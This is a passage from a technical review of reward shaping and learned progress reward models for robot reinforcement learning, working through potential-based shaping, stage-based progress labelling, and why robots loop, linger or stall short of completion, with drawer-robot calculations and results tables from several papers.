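When the final potential is zero, every failed attempt from the same starting state has the same discounted return. A robot that puts the object in the drawer but fails the task gets the same return as one that never touches the object. The rewards at individual steps still differ, but an algorithm that compares only the returns of whole episodes gets no guidance from them.

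*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) uses a compromise for agents that follow written instructions in a grid world. One classifier, trained on labelled examples, recognises when the agent has completed a simple subtask, such as going to the red ball. Another learns during training which subtasks are associated with success at the larger task. The agent receives a bonus λ for each relevant subtask, at most once per episode. If the agent succeeds at the larger task, the program scales the bonuses up to undo the discounting and subtracts them from the last reward, so the episode's return is the same as it would have been without them. If the agent fails, it keeps the bonuses.

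If the drawer robot received bonuses of 0.1 each for opening the drawer at step 20 and placing the object at step 50, potential-based shaping would subtract 0.32 when it closed the drawer at step 80. Its return would then be 0.45, the same as without bonuses, while stopping after placing the object would return 0.14. But if each bonus were above about 0.31, lingering would again be a problem, because a robot that collected both and never finished would get a higher return than one that completed the task.

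Mirchandani and colleagues therefore keep λ below γᴴr/n, where H is the time limit, r the reward for succeeding on the last possible step, and n the number of subtasks. For the drawer robot, with 200 steps and two subtasks, the limit would be 0.067. This is far below 0.31 because it allows for a competent robot that needs all 200 steps, and they suggest relaxing it when the designer knows roughly how long the task takes. They compared ELLA with training without bonuses, and with an earlier language-based method, on six tasks with three runs each. ELLA learned faster on most of them, including one where the agent had to pick up a key of the right colour before unlocking a door. It made no difference on one task, and the gain was marginal on another, which had over 1.5 million possible instructions.

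### Shaping as a starting guess

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start higher by Φ. The two agents also choose actions the same way if the choice depends only on differences between Q-values, as it does in the usual methods. A potential of 0.7 for the filled drawer is thus equivalent to an initial guess that the robot will get a return of 0.7 from there. The agent corrects this guess with enough experience, so a bad potential does not change what it should eventually learn.

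It can make learning much slower, though. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time an agent takes to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its Q-values start too low, and that optimistic initial values keep this growth polynomial when actions have predictable effects. Devlin and Kudenko show that the exact equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for agents that use neural networks instead of a table.

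Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of each state as its potential. The best move then has a shaped reward of 0, and every other move has a negative one. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had still not converged after 100,000 training steps. When the values start at 1, every untried move has a higher estimate than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, a wrong move that the agent tries early can end up with a higher estimate than the untried moves, and the agent keeps repeating it.

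Potential-based shaping can also penalize slow progress. Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is positive, a step earns positive shaping only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.007 for the filled drawer. Suppose the robot takes 30 steps to push the drawer almost shut, and the potential climbs evenly from 0.7 to 0.9. Each step adds only 0.0067, so the robot receives a small penalty for every correct movement. Waiting brings a larger penalty, and closing the drawer remains the best policy, but early in training the penalties for pushing may steer the robot away from closing it.

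### What happened in 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured such effects in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. They preregistered the main comparisons and tests. The agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A barrier with one opening crosses the grid. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed.

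Some agents trained on only this task reward. Others also received shaping from one of two potentials, based on either the straight-line distance to the goal or the shortest path around walls and lava. Each potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A further group received a forward-only bonus, which rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance and did not penalize moving away. Each combination had ten runs of 3 million steps. The table gives the average success rate on new maps after training, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets.

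| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Forward-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 100% (0) | 97% (0) | 98% (0) | 0% (10) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 76% (1) | 61% (3) | 93% (0) | 0% (10) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 96% (0) | 93% (0) | 68% (3) | not run |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 71% (2) | 71% (1) | 89% (0) | not run |

None of the 20 runs with the forward-only bonus learned either task, and the agents looped in almost every test episode. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, counting the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeating this forever earns about 2.0 after discounting. A direct run to the goal earns less than 1 in task reward and about 1 in bonuses, before discounting. The straight-line potential uses the same distances, and 17 of the 20 runs that combined it with the larger view learned, so the form of the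 bonus caused the failure.

The shortest-path potential helped at the lava crossing, where agents without shaping mostly failed by running out of time before finding the opening. In the registered test, which compared success over all of training, the benefit was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which can draw an agent towards the barrier instead of the opening, brought no detectable improvement.

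Early in training, agents ended up in lava more often with either potential than without shaping. Both potentials are negative during an episode and zero at its end, so ending the episode produces a positive shaping reward, whether in lava or at the goal. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about +0.12. This advantage disappears over a whole episode, because episodes that end in lava receive the same total shaping reward as those that reach the goal, and only reaching the goal adds the task reward, but agents early in training had not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 23 per cent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 29 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 53 per cent with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 19, 43 and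 58 per cent. The theorem does not rule out such accidents, which could damage a real robot.

The three failures in the third row of the table are more surprising, because the wall task is the easier one, all ten agents without shaping learned it, and the shortest-path potential was correct. The three agents that failed had that potential and the smaller view, and in almost every training episode they moved in loops until time ran out.

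Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a part of the shaping reward that has nothing to do with progress. The formula splits into two terms:

F = [Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] + (γ − 1)Φ(next state)

The bracketed term is the change in potential, and the other term depends only on where the agent is now. For the drawer robot, whose potential is positive, this other term is the penalty of 0.007 for each step of waiting. In the grid world, the potential is negative, so the term becomes a bonus, and an agent at the starting distance receives 0.01 per step for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall.

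The payments do not change the best policy, because they cancel in the discounted sum. Without discounting, they add up to 3.24 over 324 steps at the starting distance. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total before discounting, while those that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. PPO, the learning algorithm, works from the rewards of single steps and short stretches, which the software also rescales, so the payments could plausibly have taught the agents to loop.

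To test this, the researchers added 1 to every potential except the final one. This shift leaves the ranking of policies almost unchanged but turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Before discounting, shaping rewards now totaled −0.61 to −0.85 in episodes that ran out of time and only −0.10 to −0.16 in successful ones. Two of ten runs still never learned, and looping was no less common overall.

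Those two failures do not rule out the per-step term as the cause of the original three. The shift also takes almost 1 off the reward for the last step into the goal, which makes success harder to learn from. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs were still succeeding less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with three before the shift, so some runs may have failed for a new reason. Ten runs are also too few to tell two failures from three, and the researchers chose this experiment after seeing the first results. They conclude that the term alone does not explain the loops. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that PPO has to predict the return minus the potential, and the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, which the agent's 5-by-5 view does not show.

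These agents circled just like the ones with the forward-only bonus, but for a different reason. The forward-only bonus was a bad incentive because circling could earn as much as reaching the goal. With the correct potential, reaching the goal had the higher discounted return, but the agents failed to learn to do it. The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The registered comparison between shaped and unshaped agents on this task was not significant (p = 0.22), so it is uncertain how often a correct potential causes such failures.

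### Letting an unreliable model supply the potential

Because any potential preserves the best policy, designers can take the potential from a model they would not trust to set the reward itself. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used small vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to pick which of two camera images was closer to a written goal. They trained a network on these choices and scaled its output to between 0 and 0.9, below the task reward of 1. They used the scaled output as the potential for simulated robot arms that had to open doors, press buttons or turn on a stove burner.

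The model's answers were poor, with between 48 and 75 per cent correct across seven tasks. Always picking the same image would score 49.5 per cent. In the window-opening task, the model chose the second image in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons. Shaping with these potentials nevertheless sped up learning in the five tasks where the answers were better than chance, and helped slightly in the other two. Adding the output of a similar model directly to the task reward, without the potential-based formula, helped in two of five tasks and interfered with learning in the other three.

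Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model on the door-opening task with a program that gave a chosen share of wrong answers. When every answer was wrong, the potential steered the robot away from the goal, and early in training the robot tended to do worse than one without shaping. It still learned the task and eventually did better than the unshaped robot. They suggest that even misdirected exploration was more useful than random exploration.

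### The task reward still has to be right

In those experiments, the simulator gave an exact task reward of 1 for each step the object was in its goal position. The guarantee applies to whatever task reward the designer has written, even if it contains mistakes. If the task reward gives the drawer robot 0.5 per step for waiting and 10 for closing the drawer, waiting is worth 40 more than closing, and no potential changes that difference.

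Potential-based shaping also leaves the incentive to skip stages unchanged. Under the faulty completion check described earlier, sweeping the object onto the floor gives twice the return of storing it properly. Adding a potential that counts the stages in order changes neither return if the potential starts at zero. The robot that sweeps never receives the shaping reward for opening the drawer and placing the object, but the robot that stores the object properly has the same amount subtracted when the episode ends. To stop rewarding the sweep, the designer has to change the task reward itself, for example by checking that the object is in the drawer before giving any reward.

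## How reward models learn stages and progress from demonstrations

To train a stage estimator or a progress model, people perform the task many times, often by controlling the robot remotely. Annotators divide the recordings into stages, and a rule gives every frame a progress label between 0 and 1. A neural network learns to predict these labels from the camera images, and another rule turns its predictions into reward.

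### Labels from elapsed time and labels from stages

Progress can be labeled without annotators by dividing each frame's step number by the length of the demonstration, so the frame at step 40 of an 80-step demonstration gets 0.5. This works only if every demonstration runs at the same pace. Suppose that in one recording the object goes into the drawer at step 50 and the drawer shuts at step 80, when the recording ends. In another, the operator fumbles the grasp, so the object goes in at step 110 and the drawer shuts at step 140. An open drawer with the object inside gets 0.63 in the first recording and 0.79 in the second, and the network has to learn both values for the same picture. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider spread in recordings of people folding T-shirts with two robot arms. Some shirts take far longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt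 could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their remedy is to work out what share of the time each stage takes on average and use those shares for every recording. Progress at the end of a stage is the sum of the average shares so far. Within a stage, the label rises evenly with time:

label = (shares of all earlier stages) + (share of this stage) × (fraction of this stage's time that has passed)

Across the two drawer recordings, the average shares are 0.20 for opening, 0.51 for placing and 0.29 for closing, so the open drawer with the object inside now gets 0.71 in both. For T-shirts, grabbing and moving the shirt took 10 per cent of the time and flattening took 25 per cent, so a flattened shirt always gets 0.35.

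Within a stage, the labels still rise with elapsed time, so even a fumbled grasp counts as progress. *Grana* therefore has annotators also mark where the robot performs badly or loses progress. The label rises more slowly where the robot performs badly, and drops to its value at the start of the current stage where the robot loses progress. In a nine-stage model-airplane assembly, for example, a robot halfway through the seventh stage has a progress of 6.5/9, which falls to 6/9 if it drops a screw. Annotators needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video for this marking, compared with 2.6 when they assigned progress values directly. Reviewers accepted 90 per cent of the marked recordings without changes, compared with 76 per cent of those with directly assigned values.

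### One classifier per stage

DrS, the early design by Mu and colleagues, defines stages with short checks on the simulator's state and uses no progress labels. For opening a cabinet door, the checks are whether the gripper holds the handle, whether the door is open far enough and whether the door has stopped moving. The benchmark's hand-written reward for the same task has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers.

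For each stage k, DrS trains a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell attempts that got beyond stage k from attempts that did not. A state scores high if it resembles those in attempts that later moved on. The reward at each step is

R = k + α tanh(Dₖ)

where Dₖ is the discriminator's output and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. The reward in stage k therefore lies between k − α and k + α. The lowest reward in the next stage is k + 1 − α, which is higher than k + α whenever α is below 1/2. Mu and colleagues use 1/3, so stage 1 pays between 0.67 and 1.33 per step and stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. However badly the robot is doing in stage 2, it receives more per step than it could in stage 1.

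The discriminators learn from the agent's own successes and failures. Demonstrations are optional, although the experiments used 100 or 200 for each family of tasks. Mu and colleagues then froze the rewards and used them to train new agents on new objects. In pick-and-place, they learned the reward on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600 others. In all three families, new agents learned better with the frozen rewards than with the plain reward of k per step. In pick-and-place and tap-turning, they did about as well as with hand-written rewards. When the researchers treated pick-and-place as a single stage, however, the frozen reward failed to train new agents.

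### A stage estimate followed by a progress estimate

SARM takes as input the first frame of the episode, eight more frames taken one second apart and the positions of the robot's joints. It has no access to a simulator's state. The stage estimator outputs a probability for each stage. A second network also takes the predicted stage as input and outputs how much of that stage is done, from 0 to 1. The labelling formula then combines the predicted stage and this fraction to give the overall progress.

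Chen and colleagues annotated 700 T-shirt demonstrations, 500 with five stages and 200 with eight finer ones, and held back a tenth for testing. On the test demonstrations, SARM's mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and labelled progress) was 0.009, compared with 0.019 for ReWiND, an earlier model trained on elapsed time. The researchers also collected 36 attempts by trained robots, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. SARM sorted 35 of them correctly using its progress estimates, and ReWiND sorted 27.

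The SARM paper used its reward model mainly to choose what a robot should imitate. In behaviour cloning, a policy learns to copy the actions in demonstrations, including the clumsy ones. SARM gave more weight to segments in which it estimated that progress rose quickly. After training on 200 hours of demonstrations, the weighted policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. A policy that copied every segment equally succeeded in 1 and 0 trials respectively, and one weighted with ReWiND's estimates succeeded in 6 and 3. The quality of the progress estimates therefore mattered as well as the weighting itself.

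### Action primitives instead of task-specific stages

SARM needs new stage annotations for every task. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace these stages with 21 action primitives that recur across tasks, such as picking, placing, sweeping and folding, and one class for everything else. They trained the stage estimator on 66 hours of recordings, three for each class. It takes the robot's joint state and six frames, one second apart, from each of three cameras, and outputs one of the 22 classes.

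A separate network estimates progress from the same images, the first frame, the name of the task and the predicted primitive. It contains ten small expert networks and uses two of them for each estimate, selected by a rule that depends on the primitive. The training target is −(T − t)/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the episode. It rises from −1 at the start to 0 at completion.

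This target depends on elapsed time again, so the open drawer with the object inside gets −0.38 in one drawer recording and −0.21 in the other. The stage helps the network make its prediction but no longer makes the labels consistent. The researchers chose this target because they found it easier to adapt to robot attempts of different lengths.

A primitive also carries less information than a stage. Placing the first plate in a rack and placing the last are the same primitive, so the estimator's output does not show how many plates are already in the rack. The estimator's accuracy averaged 85 per cent over ten tasks. It was 98 per cent for folding a T-shirt but only 71 per cent for setting a table and 58 per cent for putting away an umbrella.

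Over the same ten tasks, SARM2's progress error was 0.020, 44 per cent lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The paper's abstract reports an 80 per cent reduction, but that fits only the five more familiar tasks, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.006.

### Why an accurate model errs once a policy trains on it

These error figures come from demonstrations in which competent people complete the task. Chen and colleagues also removed recordings with serious mistakes or missing stages before training SARM. A network trained on such data has little chance to learn how much progress to assign when a robot hovers for a minute, takes the object out again or shuts an empty drawer. In the demonstrations, an arm pushing a drawer shut nearly always means that the task is almost done, so the network can predict the labels well without detecting whether the object is inside.

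Training a policy on the model's scores makes such gaps matter more, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a progress model is exact in 999 of 1,000 states but gives the remaining one 0.9 when the true progress is 0.2. Its mean squared error is about 0.0005, far below SARM's 0.009. But a policy that reaches the misscored state can earn reward for doing so, and training will then lead it there more often. The policy's behaviour also changes as it learns, and *RoboLongR* (2026) notes that this can expose unreliable estimates that did no harm before.

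In one of SARM's tests, error on demonstrations was a poor guide to how well the model judged the robots' own attempts. SARM's training data include clips with a few earlier frames added at the end in reverse order, so that the robot appears to undo its work. When Chen and colleagues trained the model without these reversed frames, its error on demonstrations improved slightly, to 0.008. However, it sorted only 30 of 36 of the robots' own attempts correctly, down from 35, and tended to overrate failures.

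Rewound clips are still a poor substitute for real failures, because dropping a shirt doesn't look like folding it in reverse. ReWiND also trains on rewound clips, yet it gave a high progress score to the end of an attempt in which a robot nearly folded a shirt, crumpled it again, and put it in the corner where the folded shirt belonged. SARM's estimate matched what had happened.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found similar errors in three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and a method that prompts GPT-5 to score video frames. They compared the models' rankings of real robot attempts with those of human evaluators. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs of attempts at picking and placing, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for tool use, where guessing would give 50. In one recording, two of the models kept raising the reward while a robot pouring nuts spilled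 some outside the plate. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of recorded failures. Failures take up robot time and can damage equipment, and people who build imitation datasets usually filter them out.

One way to get such data is to label the policy's own attempts. For SARM2, people labelled about 100 attempts by the weakest policy, marking segments as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, which took two to three hours per task. Chen and colleagues adapted the reward model to these labels, then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning without further labelling. Success rose from 7 to 12 of 12 trials on folding flattened shorts, from 4 to 8 of 12 on crumpled shorts, and from 10 to 18 of 20 on cleaning a whiteboard. With a reward for success alone, success on crumpled shorts fell from 4 to 2. Crumpled shorts remained hard with SARM2 too, because it could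 not reliably judge whether each attempt had made the cloth flatter.

### Producing failures in a simulator

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generate failures automatically in *DenseReward*. Their simulated robot reaches for an object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it and places it in a container. They cause collisions by switching off collision avoidance, misses by shifting the point where the gripper closes, and drops by adding random rotations while the robot carries the object. Other runs have shaky movements or a collision followed by a recovery. A program checks that the intended failure occurred, because a badly aimed gripper sometimes catches the object anyway. The progress label rises until a collision, miss or drop and then declines.

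The dataset, which includes recordings from three other sources, has about 27,000 episodes, more than half of them failures. DenseReward receives a written instruction, the current image and two earlier ones, and outputs a progress score and the type of failure, if any. The average absolute error of its progress scores was 0.081, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. Leaving out the failures may also have shrunk the training set, which could explain part of the difference. The best existing model had an error of 0.230, but it had not trained on data labelled by the same rules. On recordings of real robots, DenseReward's error was 0.259, several times higher than in any of the simulators.

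Fang and colleagues then used the score as an additional reward for a real robot arm. Its successes rose from 6 to 8 in 10 trials at stacking cups and from 4 to 7 in 10 at putting a ball in a basket. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In simulation, the researchers added the score to a reward for success and described the results as competitive or improved.

### Withholding reward when the estimate is uncertain

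Even a large collection of failures will not include everything a policy tries. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives no reward when the robot's behaviour does not clearly match anything in a successful demonstration. It needs only one demonstration per task, which it cuts into short overlapping clips, each with a progress value based on its position in the recording. Because there is only one recording, these time-based values cannot conflict with those from another demonstration.

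A network compares the robot's last few frames with every clip in the demonstration. It learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to give high scores to clips from the same part of a video and low scores to clips from other parts, other videos or the same part played backwards. The best match supplies the progress estimate if its score passes a threshold; otherwise, the estimate stays the same. Yang and colleagues set each clip's threshold by comparing the demonstration with itself, taking the clip's highest score and subtracting a fixed margin.

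The robot receives 1 when a confident estimate exceeds the highest one so far, and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues applied this rule to one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. With RARM's estimates, the failure received half as much reward as the success. With four other models, it received 82 to 97 per cent as much. Without the threshold, RARM's estimates would have given the failure 1.89 times as much as the success. This is a single pair of attempts, but it shows how far a few false matches can distort the total reward.

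The researchers also trained real robots for 90 attempts per task and tested each over 30 trials. RoboMeter, the comparison in the second-to-last column, is a reward model built on a vision-language model.

| Task | Before training | Reward for success only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
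| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

In the handover task, RoboMeter's frequent rewards did worse than a single reward for success, so unreliable progress estimates can be worse than none. RARM has difficulty with tasks that repeat a step, because similar-looking clips then have different progress values. Yang and colleagues also leave open how well RARM handles a valid solution that differs from the demonstration.

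### What each design pays a robot that waits

Even with accurate estimates, the designs pay different amounts to a robot that stands beside the open drawer with the object inside:

| Design | Form of payment | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| DrS | Level reward at every step | About 2 per step |
| SARM, for imitation | Change in progress, used as a weight | Pauses count for at most half |
| SARM2 | Dense reward based on estimated time remaining | Zero or a penalty |
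| Grana | Increment reward | Zero |
| DenseReward, simulation | Task reward plus a small level reward | Slightly positive |
| DenseReward, real robot | Progress score minus 1 | A penalty |
| RARM | 1 for each new highest progress | Zero, or a penalty where steps have a cost |

DrS is the most exposed to lingering. It uses an unusually low discount factor of 0.8, but even then, waiting forever at a reward of 2 per step gives a discounted return of 10. If closing the drawer ended the episode with a reward of 3, the robot would get a higher return by waiting.

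SARM's imitation policy copies actions instead of maximising a sum of rewards, so it cannot learn to seek out pauses, though it may copy pauses from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether SARM2's policy receives the estimate itself or its change from step to step. Either way, the estimate is never above zero, so an accurate one gives no positive reward for waiting.

In simulation, DenseReward gives a reward every five steps, equal to its score times 5 divided by the maximum episode length. These rewards total at most 1 over an episode, the same as the reward for success. With a limit of 200 steps and a score of 0.7, the drawer robot would receive 0.0175 every five steps, or 0.0035 per step. Waiting from step 50 to the limit would give it about 0.53, less than the reward for success, so never finishing would be a poor choice. But if success ends the episode and γ is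 above about 0.997, a robot that knows the current time step gains by finishing as late as possible. On the real robot, the reward is the score minus 1, so waiting at 0.7 gives −0.3 each time and finishing sooner is better.

RARM's rule resembles the one that stopped Nouri and colleagues' arm from hovering. In simulation, Yang and colleagues also subtract 0.5 per step and add 5 for success. Each advance earns a reward of 1 whatever its size, so a false jump in progress from 0.1 to 0.9 earns only 1 and forfeits the rewards for the progress in between. The same rule gives a robot that advances in many small steps more reward than one that makes the same progress in a few large steps, up to the number of clips in the demonstration.

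## Why robots stall short of completion under learned progress rewards

*Robo-Dopamine* reports that real robots trained without potential-based shaping reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. Success on three tasks averaged 85.0 per cent with the shaping and 41.3 per cent without it. The researchers argue that the increment reward creates a "semantic trap" by rewarding the robot for holding a state of high progress instead of completing the task. Their algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that waiting returns more than finishing. A waiting robot receives no increment reward, so a robot trained on accurate progress estimates should have no reason to stop early unless the last step carries some risk.

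### A progress model built from comparisons

The progress model in *Robo-Dopamine* estimates how far a movement advanced the task. It receives a task description, images of the starting and finished states, and camera images from before and after the movement. It expresses a gain as a share of the progress that remained, and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 25 per cent, because 0.1 is a quarter of the remaining 0.4, and falling from 0.6 to 0.45 scores −25 per cent. The running total therefore stays between 0 and 1. Errors can still build up over a long attempt, so *Robo-Dopamine* averages this total with two direct estimates, one measured from the start and one from the finished state.

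The researchers trained the model on 35 million such comparisons, drawn from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. One demonstration adapts it to a new task. When they used its progress score as a potential and added a reward of 1 for completion, success on eight real tasks averaged 95.2 per cent, against 68.0 per cent with the completion reward alone. In simulation the two success rates were nearly equal, at 81.0 and 79.9 per cent, although the progress reward needed fewer attempts.

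### What the discounted sum favours

The argument for the trap starts from the discounted sum of increments. Without the γ of potential-based shaping, the middle terms do not fully cancel, and a fraction 1 − γ of each state's progress is left over. For a run that never ends, the sum is

return = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The robot cannot change Φ(s₀), so maximising the return means maximising the discounted progress in the brackets. *Robo-Dopamine* treats this as an incentive to stagnate.

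But completion is the state with the highest progress. If the robot waits forever at 0.9, the bracket adds up to 0.9/(1 − γ), and the return is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0. If it finishes on the next step and stays finished, the return is −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. Ending the episode at completion also gives 0.1, because the last state then keeps its full weight. The earlier condition for lingering, r > (1 − γ)B, gives the same answer, since the reward per step here is (1 − γ)Φ and the bonus is 1, so waiting gives a higher return only if Φ is greater than 1.

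*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) splits the same kind of reward in the same way and draws a favourable conclusion. Its model predicts how many steps remain, and the reward is how much that number falls at each step. Progress is therefore minus the number of remaining steps, which is negative until the task is done. On this scale, the leftover fraction is a penalty for each step spent away from the goal rather than a bonus for each step spent near it. Both descriptions fit, because adding a constant to every progress score leaves the differences unchanged. If *Robo-Dopamine*'s scale ran from −1 to 0, its waiting robot would appear to be penalised for the delay, even though its rewards would be exactly the same.

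Ghasemipour and colleagues trained real robots to push blocks across a table. They raised the success rate from about 62 to about 87 per cent with new episodes amounting to about 3 per cent of the relevant imitation data. An increment reward can therefore work well on real robots. However, their task was more forgiving than precise insertion, because a robot could usually push a misplaced block again. Their discount factor was also low, at 0.9.

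### Risk on the last step

Suppose that the drawer robot is at progress 0.9 and that its closing movement can fail, ending the episode at progress 0.2. If the chance of failure is q, an attempt returns on average

0.1(1 − q) − 0.7q = 0.1 − 0.8q

Waiting returns 0, so it is the better choice once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 8. The robot should accept less risk as it gets closer to the end. At progress 0.5, waiting is better only if the chance of the same failure exceeds 5 in 8, but at 0.95 that threshold falls to 1 in 16.

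The incentive to wait weakens if the robot can recover from a failed attempt. Suppose a failure leaves the episode running, the robot needs 50 steps to get back to 0.9, and the regained progress is counted when it gets there. At γ = 0.98, the value *Robo-Dopamine* used on real robots, waiting then gives a higher return than trying if the chance of failure is above about 18 per cent. Without discounting, trying again would always be better than waiting, as long as some attempt eventually succeeded.

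This choice depends heavily on the form of the reward. The table assumes that γ = 0.98, an attempt takes one step, and a failure ends the episode at 0.2.

| Reward, starting at progress 0.9 | Wait forever | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Waiting is better if failure is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress score at every step | 45 | 1 | 0.2 | Any chance, even zero |
| Increment only | 0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 12.5% |
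| Increment plus 1 for completion | 0 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 61% |
| Potential-based shaping plus 1 for completion | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Never |

In the last row, the final potential is zero, as Müller and Kudenko require for episodes that end. Waiting forever and failing then have the same return, because the task reward is 0 for both, so an attempt with any chance of success is worth making. If a failed attempt could break the drawer, the designer would have to subtract a penalty for the damage from the task reward, or the robot would take unwanted risks.

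A large completion reward reduces the problem without the shaping formula. For robots that insert objects using camera images, *Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) uses plain progress increments and adds 100 once on success. If progress runs from 0 to 1, waiting at 0.9 would earn more than trying to finish only if more than 99 per cent of attempts failed. As noted earlier, the drawback of a large bonus is that a robot also gains more by fooling the completion check.

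*Robo-Dopamine* describes the robot in its main text as preferring a safe state to a risky path towards completion. But the paper's proof does not include risk, and the conclusion does not follow without risk.

### What the 41.3 per cent can support

The ablation would be good evidence for the trap if the stalled robots received the increment reward. But neither the paper nor its appendix specifies which reward replaced the shaped one, or whether the reward of 1 for completion remained. They also don't specify which three of the eight tasks the robots performed or how many trials each average covers.

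If the replacement reward was the progress score itself, given at every step, the first row of the table applies, and waiting at 0.9 earns 45 times as much reward as finishing. The drop to 41.3 per cent would then be ordinary lingering under a level reward and would not be evidence about increments. If the replacement was the increment reward, the stalling needs another explanation, and risk is a plausible one. The eight tasks include fitting a block onto four pegs with millimetre precision and putting the cap on a pen. The progress score drops sharply when an insertion is misaligned, so a robot that often misses would learn that attempts reduce its reward.

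Such a robot may also stop improving. Early in training it could fail well over half its attempts, often enough to make waiting the better choice even with the completion reward included. Once it stops attempting the insertion, it gets no practice and its failure rate stays high. A skilled robot that failed one time in twenty would do better to finish under every reward in the table except the first. By the earlier test, which compares the stall with a competent run, the stall would then be a failure of learning, although the reward made that failure more likely.

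Whatever the replacement was, it seems to have done worse than no progress reward, since robots with only a completion reward averaged 68.0 per cent. But that average covers all eight tasks, and the three in the ablation may have been harder than the rest.

A robot can also hover because its reward stops rising. *RDA* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing rewards, includes an analysis of a failed attempt to plug in a charger. The gripper carried the charger to the socket and stayed there until the episode ended. The analysis suggests that the reward for approaching had levelled off near the socket, leaving only a bonus of 10 for inserting the charger. The reward for holding the charger was 1.0 from the eighth step onwards. If the robot received that amount at every step and success ended the episode, holding the charger for eleven steps would have earned more than the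 bonus, before discounting.

### When the same model decides that the task is done

The last row of the table assumes that the completion reward is correct. On real robots, *Robo-Dopamine* has no separate check for completion. It treats the task as complete, and gives the reward of 1, when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. The shaping theorem then guarantees that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as this learned completion reward, even if the estimate is wrong.

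Overestimating or underestimating progress can leave the task unfinished. If the threshold for success is 0.95 and the model gives 0.96 to a drawer that is almost shut, the robot receives full reward for leaving it ajar, and shaping preserves that incentive. If the model never gives a shut drawer more than 0.94, the robot never receives the completion reward, so it has no lasting incentive to shut the drawer. Random errors can also reward waiting. Suppose that the estimate for a robot hovering near the end has a 1 per cent chance of crossing 0.95 at each step, independently of earlier steps. There is then a 63 per cent chance that the program will have registered success within 100 steps.

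The researchers tested the model's judgement on 180 recorded attempts at stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk. It correctly sorted 167 of them (92.8 per cent) into successes, partial successes and failures. That is a good result, but the test required a final score above 0.8 and a high average over the last third of the attempt, so it does not show how often the 0.95 rule is wrong, particularly after a policy has trained on it. *Robo-Dopamine* also offers an optional safeguard, which gives less weight to a new estimate when the estimates measured from the start and from the goal disagree.

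Near-misses are a common source of errors in learned progress rewards. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used video-language models as the only source of reward for training robots and compared the models' estimates of success with actual success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini gave the reward, the robots failed mainly by finding behaviour that raised predicted progress without solving the task. All the models tested, including the paper's own, tended to give moderate scores when an object was close to its target or lined up with it but not in place.

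Sometimes the camera images do not show whether the task is complete. In a simulated insertion task, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so they added a small reward when the simulator confirmed success. On a real robot, a contact sensor might be able to provide that confirmation.

### Removing parts of a three-part reward

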